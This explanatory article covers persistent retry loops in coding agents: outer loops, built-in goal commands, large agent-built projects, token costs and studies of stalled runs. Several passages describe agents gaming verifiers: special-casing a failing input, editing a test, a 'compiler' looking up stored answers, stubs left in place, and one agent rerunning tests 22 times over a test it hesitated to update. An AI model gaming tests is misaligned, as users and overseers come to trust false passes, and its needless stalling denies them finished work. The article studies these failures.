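# Persistent retrying in coding agents: what it costs, what it achieves and when passing tests mislead

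## How a coding agent retries

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in repeated steps towards a goal. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools for opening files and running commands, carries out its requests and returns the results. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about these tools, defines a coding agent by its ability to execute the code it writes. The agent can therefore detect that its code is wrong and try again.

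Coding agents now retry for hours, sometimes days. Retrying solves some tasks that a single attempt would not, but it uses a lot of computation and occasionally produces code that passes every test without doing what the user asked for.

### The inner loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug. The harness sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, such as one to open a file. The harness opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then returns an edit, and the harness applies it. When the model returns a call to run the tests, the harness runs them and adds the output, including the error messages, to the conversation. The model generates another edit based on the errors, and the cycle repeats. The full record of these steps and their results is the run's trajectory.

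OpenAI explains that in Codex this inner loop repeats until the model stops making tool calls and writes a message to the user instead. OpenAI calls everything from the request to that message one turn. In the plain inner loop, the model's output therefore determines when the work ends, so a closing message that announces a fix ends the turn whether or not the fix works.

The whole conversation has to fit into the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (word fragments). Files and test output fill it quickly. OpenAI's *Prompting*, a page of the Codex manual, describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the harness summarises the conversation so far and drops what looks less relevant. This lets an agent continue for many steps, but it then works from a summary of its earlier tries. Results can also worsen before the window is full. In March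 2026, Willison put the largest windows at around a million tokens and wrote that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

### Outer loops

An outer loop is a program that restarts the agent, or picks which version it works on next, until some condition holds. The best-known one is a single line of shell script. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley invented it and named it after Ralph Wiggum, the hapless boy in *The Simpsons*, in his post *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates the post to July 2025.

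```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

The condition after "while" is always true, so each time the agent stops, the script feeds it the same file of instructions again. Each round begins with an empty context window, so all progress has to be saved on disk: the code, the specifications, a prioritised list of outstanding work, notes on how to build and run the project, and the history in Git, the version-control system. Huntley's prompt tells the agent to read the specifications and the list, choose the most important item, check that it hasn't already been implemented, write it, and test that piece of code. When the tests pass, the agent updates the list and commits the change.

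Huntley insists on one item per round because, in his experience, results get worse as the context window fills. He concedes that loading the specifications again each round is wasteful. He also has the agent write down why each test exists, because in a later round the agent won't have its earlier reasoning in the window. If a test then fails, the agent may have to decide whether to fix the code or to change or delete the test.

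That line of script never ends the loop, so Huntley watches it and stops it himself. When the list runs out or the work goes off course, he throws the list away and has the agent write a new one. Some mornings he finds a codebase that doesn't compile, and must choose between returning to an earlier commit and writing new prompts to rescue the current code. HumanLayer reports that he calls it "overbaking" when a loop runs too long and the project acquires strange additions, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. His evidence comes mostly from one project of his own, a programming language called CURSED. He thinks the method could replace most outsourced work on new projects and expects it to get such a project about 90% done, but he would not use it on an existing codebase.

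Other people soon added ways to stop the loop. Addy Osmani's *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (2026) describes a script that starts a fresh agent for each small task and keeps a file recording which tasks have passed their checks. The script stops when the agent prints an agreed completion marker or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for Claude Code, uses the same two stopping conditions but intercepts the agent's attempt to end the session and feeds the prompt back in. The round limit caps the cost. The completion marker is weak evidence that the work is done, because it is only the agent's own statement.

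Another weakness of Huntley's loop is that it returns the last round's result, even if an earlier one was better. Autoresearch, which Karpathy released in March 2026 to automate experiments on training a small language model, avoids this by keeping the best version so far, so a bad round wastes time but does no lasting damage. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 30 programming tasks ranging from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, describes Autoresearch as a single chain of refinements plus a record of the highest-scoring version.

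Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, tried a variant that same month on Liquid, his company's template engine. Willison reports that the work involved about 120 automated experiments and 93 commits, and improved speed on the benchmarks by 53%, with 974 unit tests to catch any change in behaviour. Because "make it faster" has no natural end point, such a loop runs until its budget runs out or its operator decides to stop it.

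A tree search can also go back to an earlier version and try something else. In AIDE, a system from 2025, every version of the code is a node in a tree, with the starter code at the root. At each step, the program picks the most promising version and has the agent produce a child from it by drafting a new solution, debugging or improving the code. The agent sees only the path from the root to that version. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the search runs for a fixed number of steps, which typically takes two to four hours, and then returns the version with the highest score.

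Both loops need a score to rank versions, and in coding work that score is often the share of tests passed. The test results then determine both what the agent fixes next and which version the loop keeps.

### Loops inside the products

By the spring of 2026, the makers of coding agents had built outer loops into their tools. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex at the end of April. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it the company's own version of the Ralph loop. The Japanese technology site gihyo.jp (2026) reported that the command left its experimental phase on 21 May, and that OpenAI promised Codex would keep working "even across hours or days". Claude Code gained a command of the same name in May, according to the vendor blog Inventive HQ. In both products, the user types a condition and the agent keeps starting new turns until the condition is met, but the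 products differ in what decides that it has been met.

Claude Code uses a second model to decide whether the agent should keep working, as described in Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. After each turn, the harness sends the goal condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns one of three verdicts with a short reason. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent takes another turn with the reason as guidance. The loop ends if the verdict is "met" or "impossible", or if the agent goes several turns in a row without using tools.

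The judging model reads only the transcript and can't run commands or open files. Anthropic therefore advises users to write conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate, such as a test command that exits without error. It also suggests stating what must not change ("no other test file is modified") and setting a limit, such as 20 turns. The restriction on test files is worth including because an agent could loosen a test, run the suite and produce a real report of success. The small judging model would then have to detect the earlier edit in the transcript and have a basis for rejecting the result. A user who wants a firmer check can write a "stop hook", a script that runs after every turn and can test the code directly.

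In Codex, the working model marks its own goal complete. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* requires it first to check the objective against concrete evidence such as changed files, test results and logs. Willison thinks OpenAI implemented the feature mainly through prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn. If he is right, this check is largely an instruction, which the model may follow well or badly. The limits on continuing are firmer. When the token budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work and summarise progress and obstacles, and OpenAI states that reaching the budget doesn't count as finishing. If a continuation turn contains no tool call, the harness holds back the next one.

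### Tenacity and bloat

Loops like these only make sense if the model uses the extra rounds well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported in *LLM Coding Notes* (26 January 2026) that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025, and that agents wrote about 80% of it in December. In October he had still said that such agents "just don't work", but according to The Decoder's article *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, their tenacity was what later impressed him most. They don't tire or get discouraged, and they keep working on problems that a person would have given up on long before.

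In the same notes, Karpathy complained that the models make wrong assumptions and build on them without checking. They also leave dead code behind and write bloated, brittle constructions of 1,000 lines that they will cut to 100 when asked. He compared the errors to those of a hasty junior developer and advised anyone with code that matters to watch the agents closely.

These are one programmer's impressions of models that newer ones have since replaced. Still, the praise and the complaint are related. The designer Matt Webb, whom Willison quotes, wrote in March 2026 that an agent with a problem and a while loop will eventually solve it, even if that takes a trillion tokens. He added that people want problems solved quickly and in a way they can maintain. Persistence gets an agent to a passing result, but there are usually several possible ones, and persistence doesn't affect which one the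 agent reaches.

### Five tests, one failure

Take a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The specification gives the calendar rule in full: years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100, unless they are also divisible by 400. The agent's first version is this:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Five tests check the years 1900, 1996, 2019, 2023 and 2024. Only the test for 1900 fails, because the function returns "true" and 1900 was not a leap year.

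The agent can repair the logic by adding the rule about centuries. It can special-case the failing input by adding a line that returns "false" when the year is 1900 and leaving the rest of the code unchanged. Or it can change the expected answer for 1900 to "true" in the test file. After any of these changes, all five tests pass on the next run. A loop that runs until all tests pass would stop there, and a loop that ranks versions by score would rank the real repair no higher than the other two.

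Those five are visible tests, meaning the agent can run them or see their results while it works. Suppose the user has kept back two more, for the years 2000 and 2100. These are held-out tests, which the agent never sees and which are used only to judge the finished code. The real repair passes both, but the other two versions fail the one for 2100.

The verifier is whatever decides that a submission is acceptable. It may be a test suite, a person, or a model acting as judge, as in Claude Code's `/goal`. A false pass occurs when the verifier accepts code that doesn't meet the specification. The special case and the edited test both produce false passes. Both are also examples of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. The edited test is easier to catch, because running a clean copy of the original test file exposes it.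 The special case still passes that file, so catching it requires testing a year outside the original five.

Now suppose the agent tries to implement the logic but gets only half of it, and writes that no year divisible by 100 is a leap year. This version also passes all five visible tests and handles 2100 correctly, but it gets 2000 wrong.

| Change | Visible tests | Year 2000 | Year 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
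| Full calendar rule | 5 of 5 | right | right |
| Special case for 1900 | 5 of 5 | right | wrong |
| Edited test for 1900 | 5 of 5, as edited | right | wrong |
| Half the century rule | 5 of 5 | wrong | right |

Hardly anyone would call the half-rule cheating. It is a sincere attempt that happens to be brittle, and yet its scores match those of the special case exactly: five of five visible tests, one of two held-out ones. To tell them apart somebody has to read the code. The line about 1900 has no use except to pass one test, whereas the half-rule is a general claim about the calendar that holds for most centuries. (One needn't settle whether a language model intends anything in order to draw this distinction.)

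Zhao and colleagues encounter the same difficulty in much larger programs. They define the "reward hacking gap" as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on held-out tests. By this measure, the special case and the half-rule would each have a gap of 50 points. When they inspected the programs with such gaps, they found a few deliberate exploits, including a "compiler" that merely looked up stored answers to the visible tests. Much more often, they found what they call feature isolation. In one SQL database, the agent had written a separate handler for each type of command. Every handler passed its own tests, but the handlers shared no record of tables and columns, so queries that combined several commands failed. The database passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues say that this is not deliberate hacking. Their name for the gap is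 therefore somewhat misleading, because a large gap is poor evidence of a deliberate shortcut, even though it is good evidence of a false pass.

Huntley found that Claude tended to write placeholders, stubs that compile but do little, and he blamed training that rewards code for compiling. His prompt forbids them in capital letters. He warns that the agent may ignore this instruction early on, and suggests running more loops to find the stubs and add them to the to-do list. A stub can be a legitimate first step, but if no later loop replaces it, the finished program can pass its checks with that part still missing.

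The remedies also differ. Banning special-casing or locking the test file could prevent the two shortcuts in the leap-year example, but neither would prevent the half-rule. The agent needs a test on the year 2000, or a reader who knows the calendar, to catch that mistake.

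## What repeated attempts achieve and what they cost

### A C compiler in two weeks

An outer loop can produce programs far larger than an agent could write in one session. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler has 100,000 lines and is written in the programming language Rust. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 Claude Code sessions, the agents consumed 2 billion input tokens, about a million per session, and generated 140 million output tokens. The total cost was just under $20,000, or about $10 per session.

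The agents had no internet access and could use only Rust's standard library. Their compiler can build the Linux 6.9 kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It also compiles the databases SQLite, PostgreSQL and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Carlini put each agent in an endless loop like Huntley's, with a prompt to break the problem into small pieces, track them and continue until the result is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that killed the shell running it. Each agent works on its own copy of the code. Before starting a task, an agent claims it by writing a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, Git forces the later one to pick another. No agent directs the others, and each usually takes the next obvious problem. An agent stuck on a bug often keeps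 a list of failed approaches.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the feedback they gave. He warns that the agents will work on whatever the verifier rewards, so they will solve the wrong problem unless the verifier is nearly perfect. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, and added tests for the mistakes he saw the agents make. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added an automatic check on new commits and stricter rules against breaking existing code.

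He also designed the test output for a language model. The test script prints a few lines at most and writes the rest to a log file, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search finds both. Because the agents can't tell how much time has passed and would run tests for hours, he added a fast mode that runs only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent gets the same sample every time, so it can detect when its own change has broken something. Different agents get different samples, so together they cover all the tests.

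Running 16 agents at once worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel is one enormous task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini got around this with a new script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established open-source compiler, and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the script could narrow the search by compiling more of those files with GCC. Different agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

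The compiler project is evidence of what repeated attempts can do with unusually good feedback, since few projects have anything like GCC to compare against. Even then, the attempts reached a limit. Carlini tried hard to remove several remaining faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes and new features kept breaking what already worked. For the 16-bit mode in which x86 machines begin to start Linux, the agents' compiler produces more than 60 kilobytes of code, but Linux allows only 32. The compiler therefore "simply cheats", as Carlini puts it, and calls GCC instead. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a runnable program, were still buggy when he wrote, and it can't build some projects. The code it generates is less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

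A better model made a difference that more rounds apparently did not. Carlini had set the same task to every model in the Claude 4 series. The early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. He reckons that $20,000 is a fraction of what writing the compiler himself would have cost. He also came away uneasy, because it is easy to see tests pass and assume that the job is done, and in his experience it rarely is. (The agents could run the test suites as they worked, so the 99% is a score on visible tests.)

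### The Bun port

A still more expensive project that spring moved Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), described the move in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* and said a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did much of the work. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner now works there, so he too is reporting on his employer's model.

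Bun's Zig code had 535,496 lines, excluding comments, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite it by hand, during which users would see nothing new. He discussed the work with Claude for about three hours before coding began. The cost figure comes from a weaker source, *The Rustification of Bun*, an article reposted on a web forum. It reports that the job took 11 days, cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices and produced more than a million lines of Rust. On those figures, the port cost about 31 cents per line of the original code, compared with 20 cents per line for the compiler.

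Willison mentions two kinds of checks: trial runs and adversarial review, in which reviewers are assigned to look for faults in the work. Daily use is better evidence. Sumner says that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, that it starts 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison found the Bun version number 1.4.0 in his own copy of Claude Code, when the latest release on GitHub was 1.3.14. This supports the claim that Anthropic ships the new version, but it doesn't show how many faults the port introduced. A port also has an advantage over most new software, because the old program already demonstrates what the new one should do.

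### What each further attempt adds

Neither Carlini nor Sumner could say how much of the result a single attempt would have achieved. Measuring that requires running one model on many tasks and counting how many are solved after each attempt. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count for a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check the fix.

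Liufu and colleagues gave the agent up to 100 rounds of tool calls per attempt, then ran the benchmark's tests on the patch it submitted. If the patch failed, a controller restored the original code and started another attempt, giving the agent the issue, its rejected patch and the output of the failed tests. The controller stopped at the first success or when the budget of attempts ran out. The researchers ran the whole procedure three times and averaged the results. They also trained a second version of the model by reinforcement learning, in which each failed attempt led to one more attempt with feedback, and each attempt earned a reward only for its own result.

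| Attempts allowed | Solved by original model | Tokens per task | Solved by trained model | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9% | 2.36M | 41.7% | 1.89M |
| 2 | 36.3% | 4.06M | 52.8% | 3.15M |
| 5 | 50.7% | 8.22M | 63.0% | 5.95M |
| 10 | 60.5% | 13.57M | 70.3% | 9.53M |
| 11 | 61.1% | 14.51M | 70.7% | 10.17M |

The original model solved nearly twice as many tasks with five attempts as with one, using about three and a half times as many tokens. Five more attempts raised the share of tasks solved from about half to about 60%. Additional solutions tended to take more tokens as the attempts went on, though not at every step. The first attempt used about 8 million tokens per task solved, the second about 20 million per additional task solved, and the tenth about 73 million. These token counts are estimates and include tokens used on unsolved tasks.

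If each attempt had the same 27.9% chance of success on every task, five attempts would solve 81% of the tasks and eleven would solve 97%. The actual figures are 51% and 61%, presumably mainly because tasks differ in difficulty. The model solves the easy ones early, so later attempts go almost entirely to tasks on which it has little chance. Combining the three runs, which allows up to 33 attempts at each task, raises the original model's total to 73.2%.

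On tasks where its first attempt had failed, the original Qwen3.5-4B model did worse when it was shown its rejected patch and the test output than when it started afresh. Its second attempt succeeded 11.6% of the time with this feedback and 13.7% without it. A version trained in the usual way, on independent attempts, showed the same pattern (15.7% against 18.6%). Only the version trained to recover from failures did better with the feedback (19.0% against 17.0%). Even that version did worse with the rejected patch alone than with no feedback, and it did slightly better with the test output alone than with both. Liufu and colleagues show a case from the astronomy library Astropy in which the conventionally trained model saw its patch fail and then submitted the same patch again. Qwen3.5-4B is small, and larger models may well make better use of their mistakes, but it isn't safe to assume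 that an agent with a record of its failures will do better than one starting from scratch.

The whole curve depends on the benchmark's tests, which determine when the controller stops, supply the feedback and decide the final score. Attempts after the first success are not counted. A user with a new bug seldom has such tests, and without them can't tell which attempt to stop at. At the average of 2.4 million tokens per attempt, running all eleven attempts on every task would take roughly 26 million tokens per task instead of 14.5 million, and the user would still have to choose among eleven patches. With weaker tests, the loop would sometimes stop early on a false pass. Liufu and colleagues therefore describe their results as "verifier-assisted" and leave recovery with the verifiers people have in practice to future work.

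### Why long runs are dear

A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to send the conversation again every time. Suppose a run starts with a context of *s* tokens (instructions, tool descriptions and the task) and each call adds *a* tokens of model output and tool results. The first call sends *s* tokens, the second *s* + *a*, the third *s* + 2*a*, and so on. After *n* calls the total input is:

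```
ns + an(n - 1)/2
```

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. With *s* = 20,000 and *a* = 2,000, a run of 100 calls uses 11.9 million input tokens, and a run of 200 calls uses 43.8 million, about 3.7 times as many.

Providers reduce this cost by caching the part of the conversation that the model has already processed and charging much less to reuse it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a twentieth of the ordinary input price of $4. Writing tokens into the cache costs 1.25 times the ordinary price if the entry lasts five minutes, and twice the ordinary price if it lasts an hour. In a cached run, each token incurs the writing price once and the reading price on every later call. The table below applies the five-minute cache prices to the example. It excludes output charges, which depend on how much of each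 addition the model writes itself.

| Run | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 calls | 11.9M | $47.60 | $3.43 |
| 200 calls | 43.8M | $175.20 | $10.77 |
| 2 runs of 100 calls | 23.8M | $95.20 | $6.85 |
| 4 runs of 50 calls | 13.8M | $55.20 | $5.03 |

Caching removes more than 90% of the input cost here, but doubling the number of calls still triples the bill. If the agent starts a test suite that takes ten minutes, the five-minute cache entry expires and the harness has to pay to write the entire history to the cache again. By the hundredth call that history is 218,000 tokens long, so that one call costs $1.09 instead of about 5 cents. An hour-long cache avoids this but raises the cost of the 100-call run from $3.43 to $4.08.

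Restarting with a fresh context, as Huntley's loop does after every round, cuts the cost because the history begins again at 20,000 tokens. Two runs of 100 calls use a little over half the input of one run of 200. Their context also peaks at 218,000 tokens, compared with 418,000 for the single long run. Willison says models often do better below 200,000.

A restart loses everything the agent knew but didn't write down. Carlini saw his agents take significant time to find their way around the project at the start of each session, so he had them keep detailed notes on its current state. In the example, the second run of 100 calls could make nearly 70 extra calls to reread files before the restart stopped saving money, or nearly 60 with caching, so restarting is usually cheaper. A missing note can do more damage than the rereading, because the new session may retry an approach that an earlier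 one had already found doesn't work. However, the results from Qwen3.5-4B suggest that forgetting a failed patch sometimes helps.

Restarting too often also raises the cost, because every new run has to write its starting context into the cache again. With caching, ten runs of 20 calls would cost $4.34 and twenty runs of 10 calls would cost $4.81, not counting the cost of agents rereading files.

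### The price of one accepted solution

The cost of a single run matters less than the cost of getting a solution. Let *S* be the cost of a successful attempt, *F* the cost of a failed one and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and *p* stays the same, an average of (1 − *p*)/*p* attempts fail before one succeeds. The expected cost per accepted solution is therefore:

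```
S + F(1 - p)/p
```

Suppose a successful attempt costs $2 and a failed one costs $5. If one attempt in four succeeds, three fail on average before the success, and the solution costs $17. If one in twenty succeeds, nineteen fail on average first, and the solution costs $97. Failures account for $95 of that, so the price of the successful attempt hardly affects the total.

An average success rate can badly understate the cost per solution. In a batch where half the tasks have a 45% chance of success per attempt and half have a 5% chance, the easier tasks cost about $8 each to solve and the harder ones $97, so the average is about $53. An estimate based on the average success rate of 25% would be only $17. If the agent can't solve a task, the cost keeps growing until a stopping rule ends the loop.

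The formula also counts every solution the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. If one accepted solution in five is a false pass, $17 per accepted solution becomes about $21 per correct one, excluding the cost of finding out which are wrong. A lenient verifier raises *p* by accepting bad solutions, which makes retrying look cheaper than it is.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives real values for these quantities. It tested four coding agents on 404 bugs, 372 from Java projects and 32 from Python projects, that each need changes in at least two separate places. The agents worked on the Java bugs between September and November 2025 and on the Python bugs in April and May 2026, using the same models throughout. A repair counted as successful if the code compiled and passed all the available tests.

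| Agent and model | Bugs repaired | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure | Cost per repaired bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | $1.88 | $3.69 | $2.17 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87% | $0.17 | $0.30 | $0.22 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | $0.37 | $2.02 | $3.05 |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 27% | $0.49 | $0.62 | $2.17 |

Failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones and took 724 seconds on average, compared with 286. Gemini CLI spent 88% of its money on bugs it didn't fix. The formula gives each agent's cost per repaired bug almost to the cent because it is equivalent to dividing total spending by the number of successes. Each agent tried each bug only once, so the last column spreads the cost of the failures over the repaired bugs. It doesn't predict what retrying the failures would cost, because those bugs are likely to have a much lower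 *p* than the average.

Claude Code repaired 375 bugs and Qwen Code repaired 109. A successful repair with Qwen Code cost about a quarter as much as one with Claude Code, but Qwen Code failed so often that both agents cost the same per repaired bug once failed attempts are counted.

Codex doesn't log token counts, so Nashid and colleagues estimated them from the text of its prompts and responses. They arrived at about 92,000 input tokens per successful repair, while Gemini CLI and Qwen Code each used more than a million. The estimate may have missed much of the history that the harness resends on each call, in which case Codex used considerably more tokens than reported.

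### Does spending more help?

Hard tasks both take longer and fail more often, so these ratios don't show that long, expensive runs fail because they are long. The bugs that Nashid and colleagues' agents failed to repair tended to need changes that differed more from one another and were further apart in the code. Some of the extra cost of failed runs therefore comes from working on harder bugs.

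The study in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) can partly separate the two. Eight models each attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified four times, using the same harness, OpenHands. The models, all from 2025, were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder.

On average, the agents' tasks took about 3,500 times as many tokens as single-round questions about code and about 1,200 times as many as conversations about a programming problem. Most of the difference was input tokens, as the formula for repeated calls predicts. Bai and colleagues broke down the costs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that cached history was the largest cost in every phase of the work, despite its low price per token.

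Across tasks, higher spending went with lower accuracy, but harder tasks may both cost more and be solved less often. Bai and colleagues therefore also ranked each model's four runs on the same task by cost. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The most expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

Even this comparison doesn't show what would happen if an agent with a given problem were allowed to use more tokens. An agent that finds the right fix early usually stops early, and one that takes a wrong turn keeps going. In that case, the high token use is a result of the run going badly, not the cause. Liufu and colleagues come closer to an experiment because they set the token budget themselves, and agents with a larger budget solved more tasks. The extra tokens went to new attempts from clean code, with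 a judge to recognise success. Bai and colleagues mostly measured agents carrying on within a single attempt, where the extra tokens often went to repeating earlier work.

Models differ in how many extra tokens they use on tasks they can't solve. There were 100 tasks that all eight models failed and 230 that all eight solved. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 each used less than half a million more tokens per task on those they failed than on those they solved, while Kimi K2 used about two million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models have no reliable way to recognise that they can't solve a task, so they keep exploring and retrying.

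Users also can't easily predict which tasks will use many tokens. Human experts' estimates of how long each task would take a developer were only weak predictors of token use. About 7% of the tasks they expected to take less than 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task they expected to take over an hour. Bai and colleagues also had the agents inspect the code and predict their own token use before starting work. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's predictions were too low.

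The same weak link between token use and output appears in ordinary work. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, matched the tokens used by 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains with the code changes they committed over five weeks in June, July and August 2026. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the 90th percentile of token use was between 39 and 240 times the 10th.

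Commits are a narrow measure of value, though, because they leave out research, planning, code review and discarded prototypes. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff said in 89% of their evaluations of coding agents that they had used the agent that week for something other than writing code. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that at most about two-fifths of the tokens were unrelated to the number of commits in the same week, and they can't tell how many of those tokens were wasted. The engineers also chose how much to use the agents, so the 10% doesn't show what would happen if a company made them spend more.

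In the records, a typical call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. In weeks when engineers spent more than their commits would predict, 31% of calls came from sessions longer than two hours, compared with 18% in their other weeks. Generated text made up less than 1% of the tokens in both kinds of week, so almost all the extra spending was on context sent to the model.

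## How long runs stall and how they end

An agent has stalled when it keeps acting without getting closer to a solution. Suppose two agents each run a test suite ten times. The first changes the code before every run, so that each result rules out another idea. The second has stalled, because it runs the same tests on the same code and gets the same three failures every time. The difference is whether each retry uses information the last one didn't have. Usually that means new code, but rerunning old code can also be worthwhile if the agent asks for more detailed output or suspects that a test fails at random. An agent that keeps editing the code can also be stalled if every edit rests on the same wrong diagnosis.

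In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) looked for this difference in 120 runs by three older agents. They labelled whether each step's result informed the next action, and counted it as repetition when an agent did the same thing twice in a row with no new effect. Successful runs mixed exploring, explaining, fixing and testing. Failed runs tended to repeat identical actions without making progress, or to make a series of fixes with no test in between. Only about 30 of the runs were successful, so the evidence is limited, but later and larger studies found similar behaviour.

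### Rerunning tests on unchanged code

In the simplest kind of stall, an agent repeats the same tests without changing the code. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal open-source harness, with Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax-M3 or Qwen-3.5 Plus. The researchers counted how often the agent repeated the same tests between consecutive code changes, excluding the last repetition each time because the agent may have needed it to decide what to do next.

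Agents reran tests in this way on 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. The reruns made up at most 5.4% of a task's cost. MiniMax-M3 reran tests most often, about five times per task. Hu and colleagues traced the reruns to three common causes.

A run can stall because the agent doesn't know how the project runs its tests. On a bug in Django, a Python web framework, Claude Code tried eight times to run one test file with a standard command that couldn't find the module. It looked at how Django organises its tests only after the eighth failure, then found the project's own test script and passed all 31 tests with it.

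Runs also stall when the agent can't read the output, often because it has cut the output short. On a bug in the mathematics library SymPy, MiniMax-M3 ran the same test eight times within nine steps, each time filtering the output differently in search of an error message. When it set its own changes aside and ran the test again, it discovered that the failure came from an incompatibility with the installed version of Python. Saving the full output to a file the first time would have made most of those runs unnecessary.

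In other cases the agent has a clear result and doesn't act on it. On another Django bug, Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 changed the code at step 66, and a single test then failed. That test checked for the old behaviour, which the bug report asked to remove, so the right response was to update the test. The agent identified this option in its reasoning but kept returning to whether the instructions allowed it. It ran one test suite 22 times and another test 18 times without changing anything else, until it ran out of steps and failed the task. A rule against editing tests, like the one Anthropic recommends for `/goal`, protects against false passes, but it could leave an agent stuck in the same way when a test is out of date.

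Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reruns to recover lost output can be reasonable, so their count includes some useful work. It also leaves out agents that stall while editing.

Hu and colleagues' most effective remedy was to add seven general principles, which they wrote themselves, to the system prompt. These include learning how the project runs its tests, capturing the output, rerunning tests only when the code has changed or new evidence calls for it, and breaking out of unproductive loops. They tried the principles with all four agents on 200 further tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from SWE-bench Pro, where the agents solve a smaller share. Reruns fell in six of the eight combinations of agent and benchmark, by up to 39%, and rose in the other two. The largest rise was 46%, for Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, but only from about 0.5 reruns per task to 0.7.

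The principles cut the cost per task by between 8% and 42% in six of the eight combinations, more than random variation would explain, and barely changed the share of tasks solved. Mini-SWE-Agent with Sonnet 4.6 went from about $0.64 per task to $0.37 on SWE-bench Verified. The principles also discouraged agents from rereading code and rewriting nearly identical scripts, so fewer test runs can explain only part of the saving. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the changes in the number of reruns are statistically significant, because that number varies so much between repeats of the same experiment.

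### Past the point of recovery

Counting repeated actions wouldn't catch an agent that is building the wrong thing. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, not the SpecBench team) examines how such runs go wrong. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three harnesses and seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of these runs, 1,184 failed.

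The researchers marked up to three steps in each failed run. The decisive error is the mistake that determined the failure. Lock-in is the point after which the agent never made a correct recovery. They also marked the earliest visible sign that something was wrong, if there was one. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently read the whole run and decided the final labels.

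Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were locked in by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came around step 16, and the median failed run lasted 27 steps, so agents often continued well beyond lock-in. These medians suggest about five steps in which to recover, but within individual runs the median gap between decisive error and lock-in was only one step. (Some runs had much longer. In 239 of them, more than ten steps passed before lock-in.)

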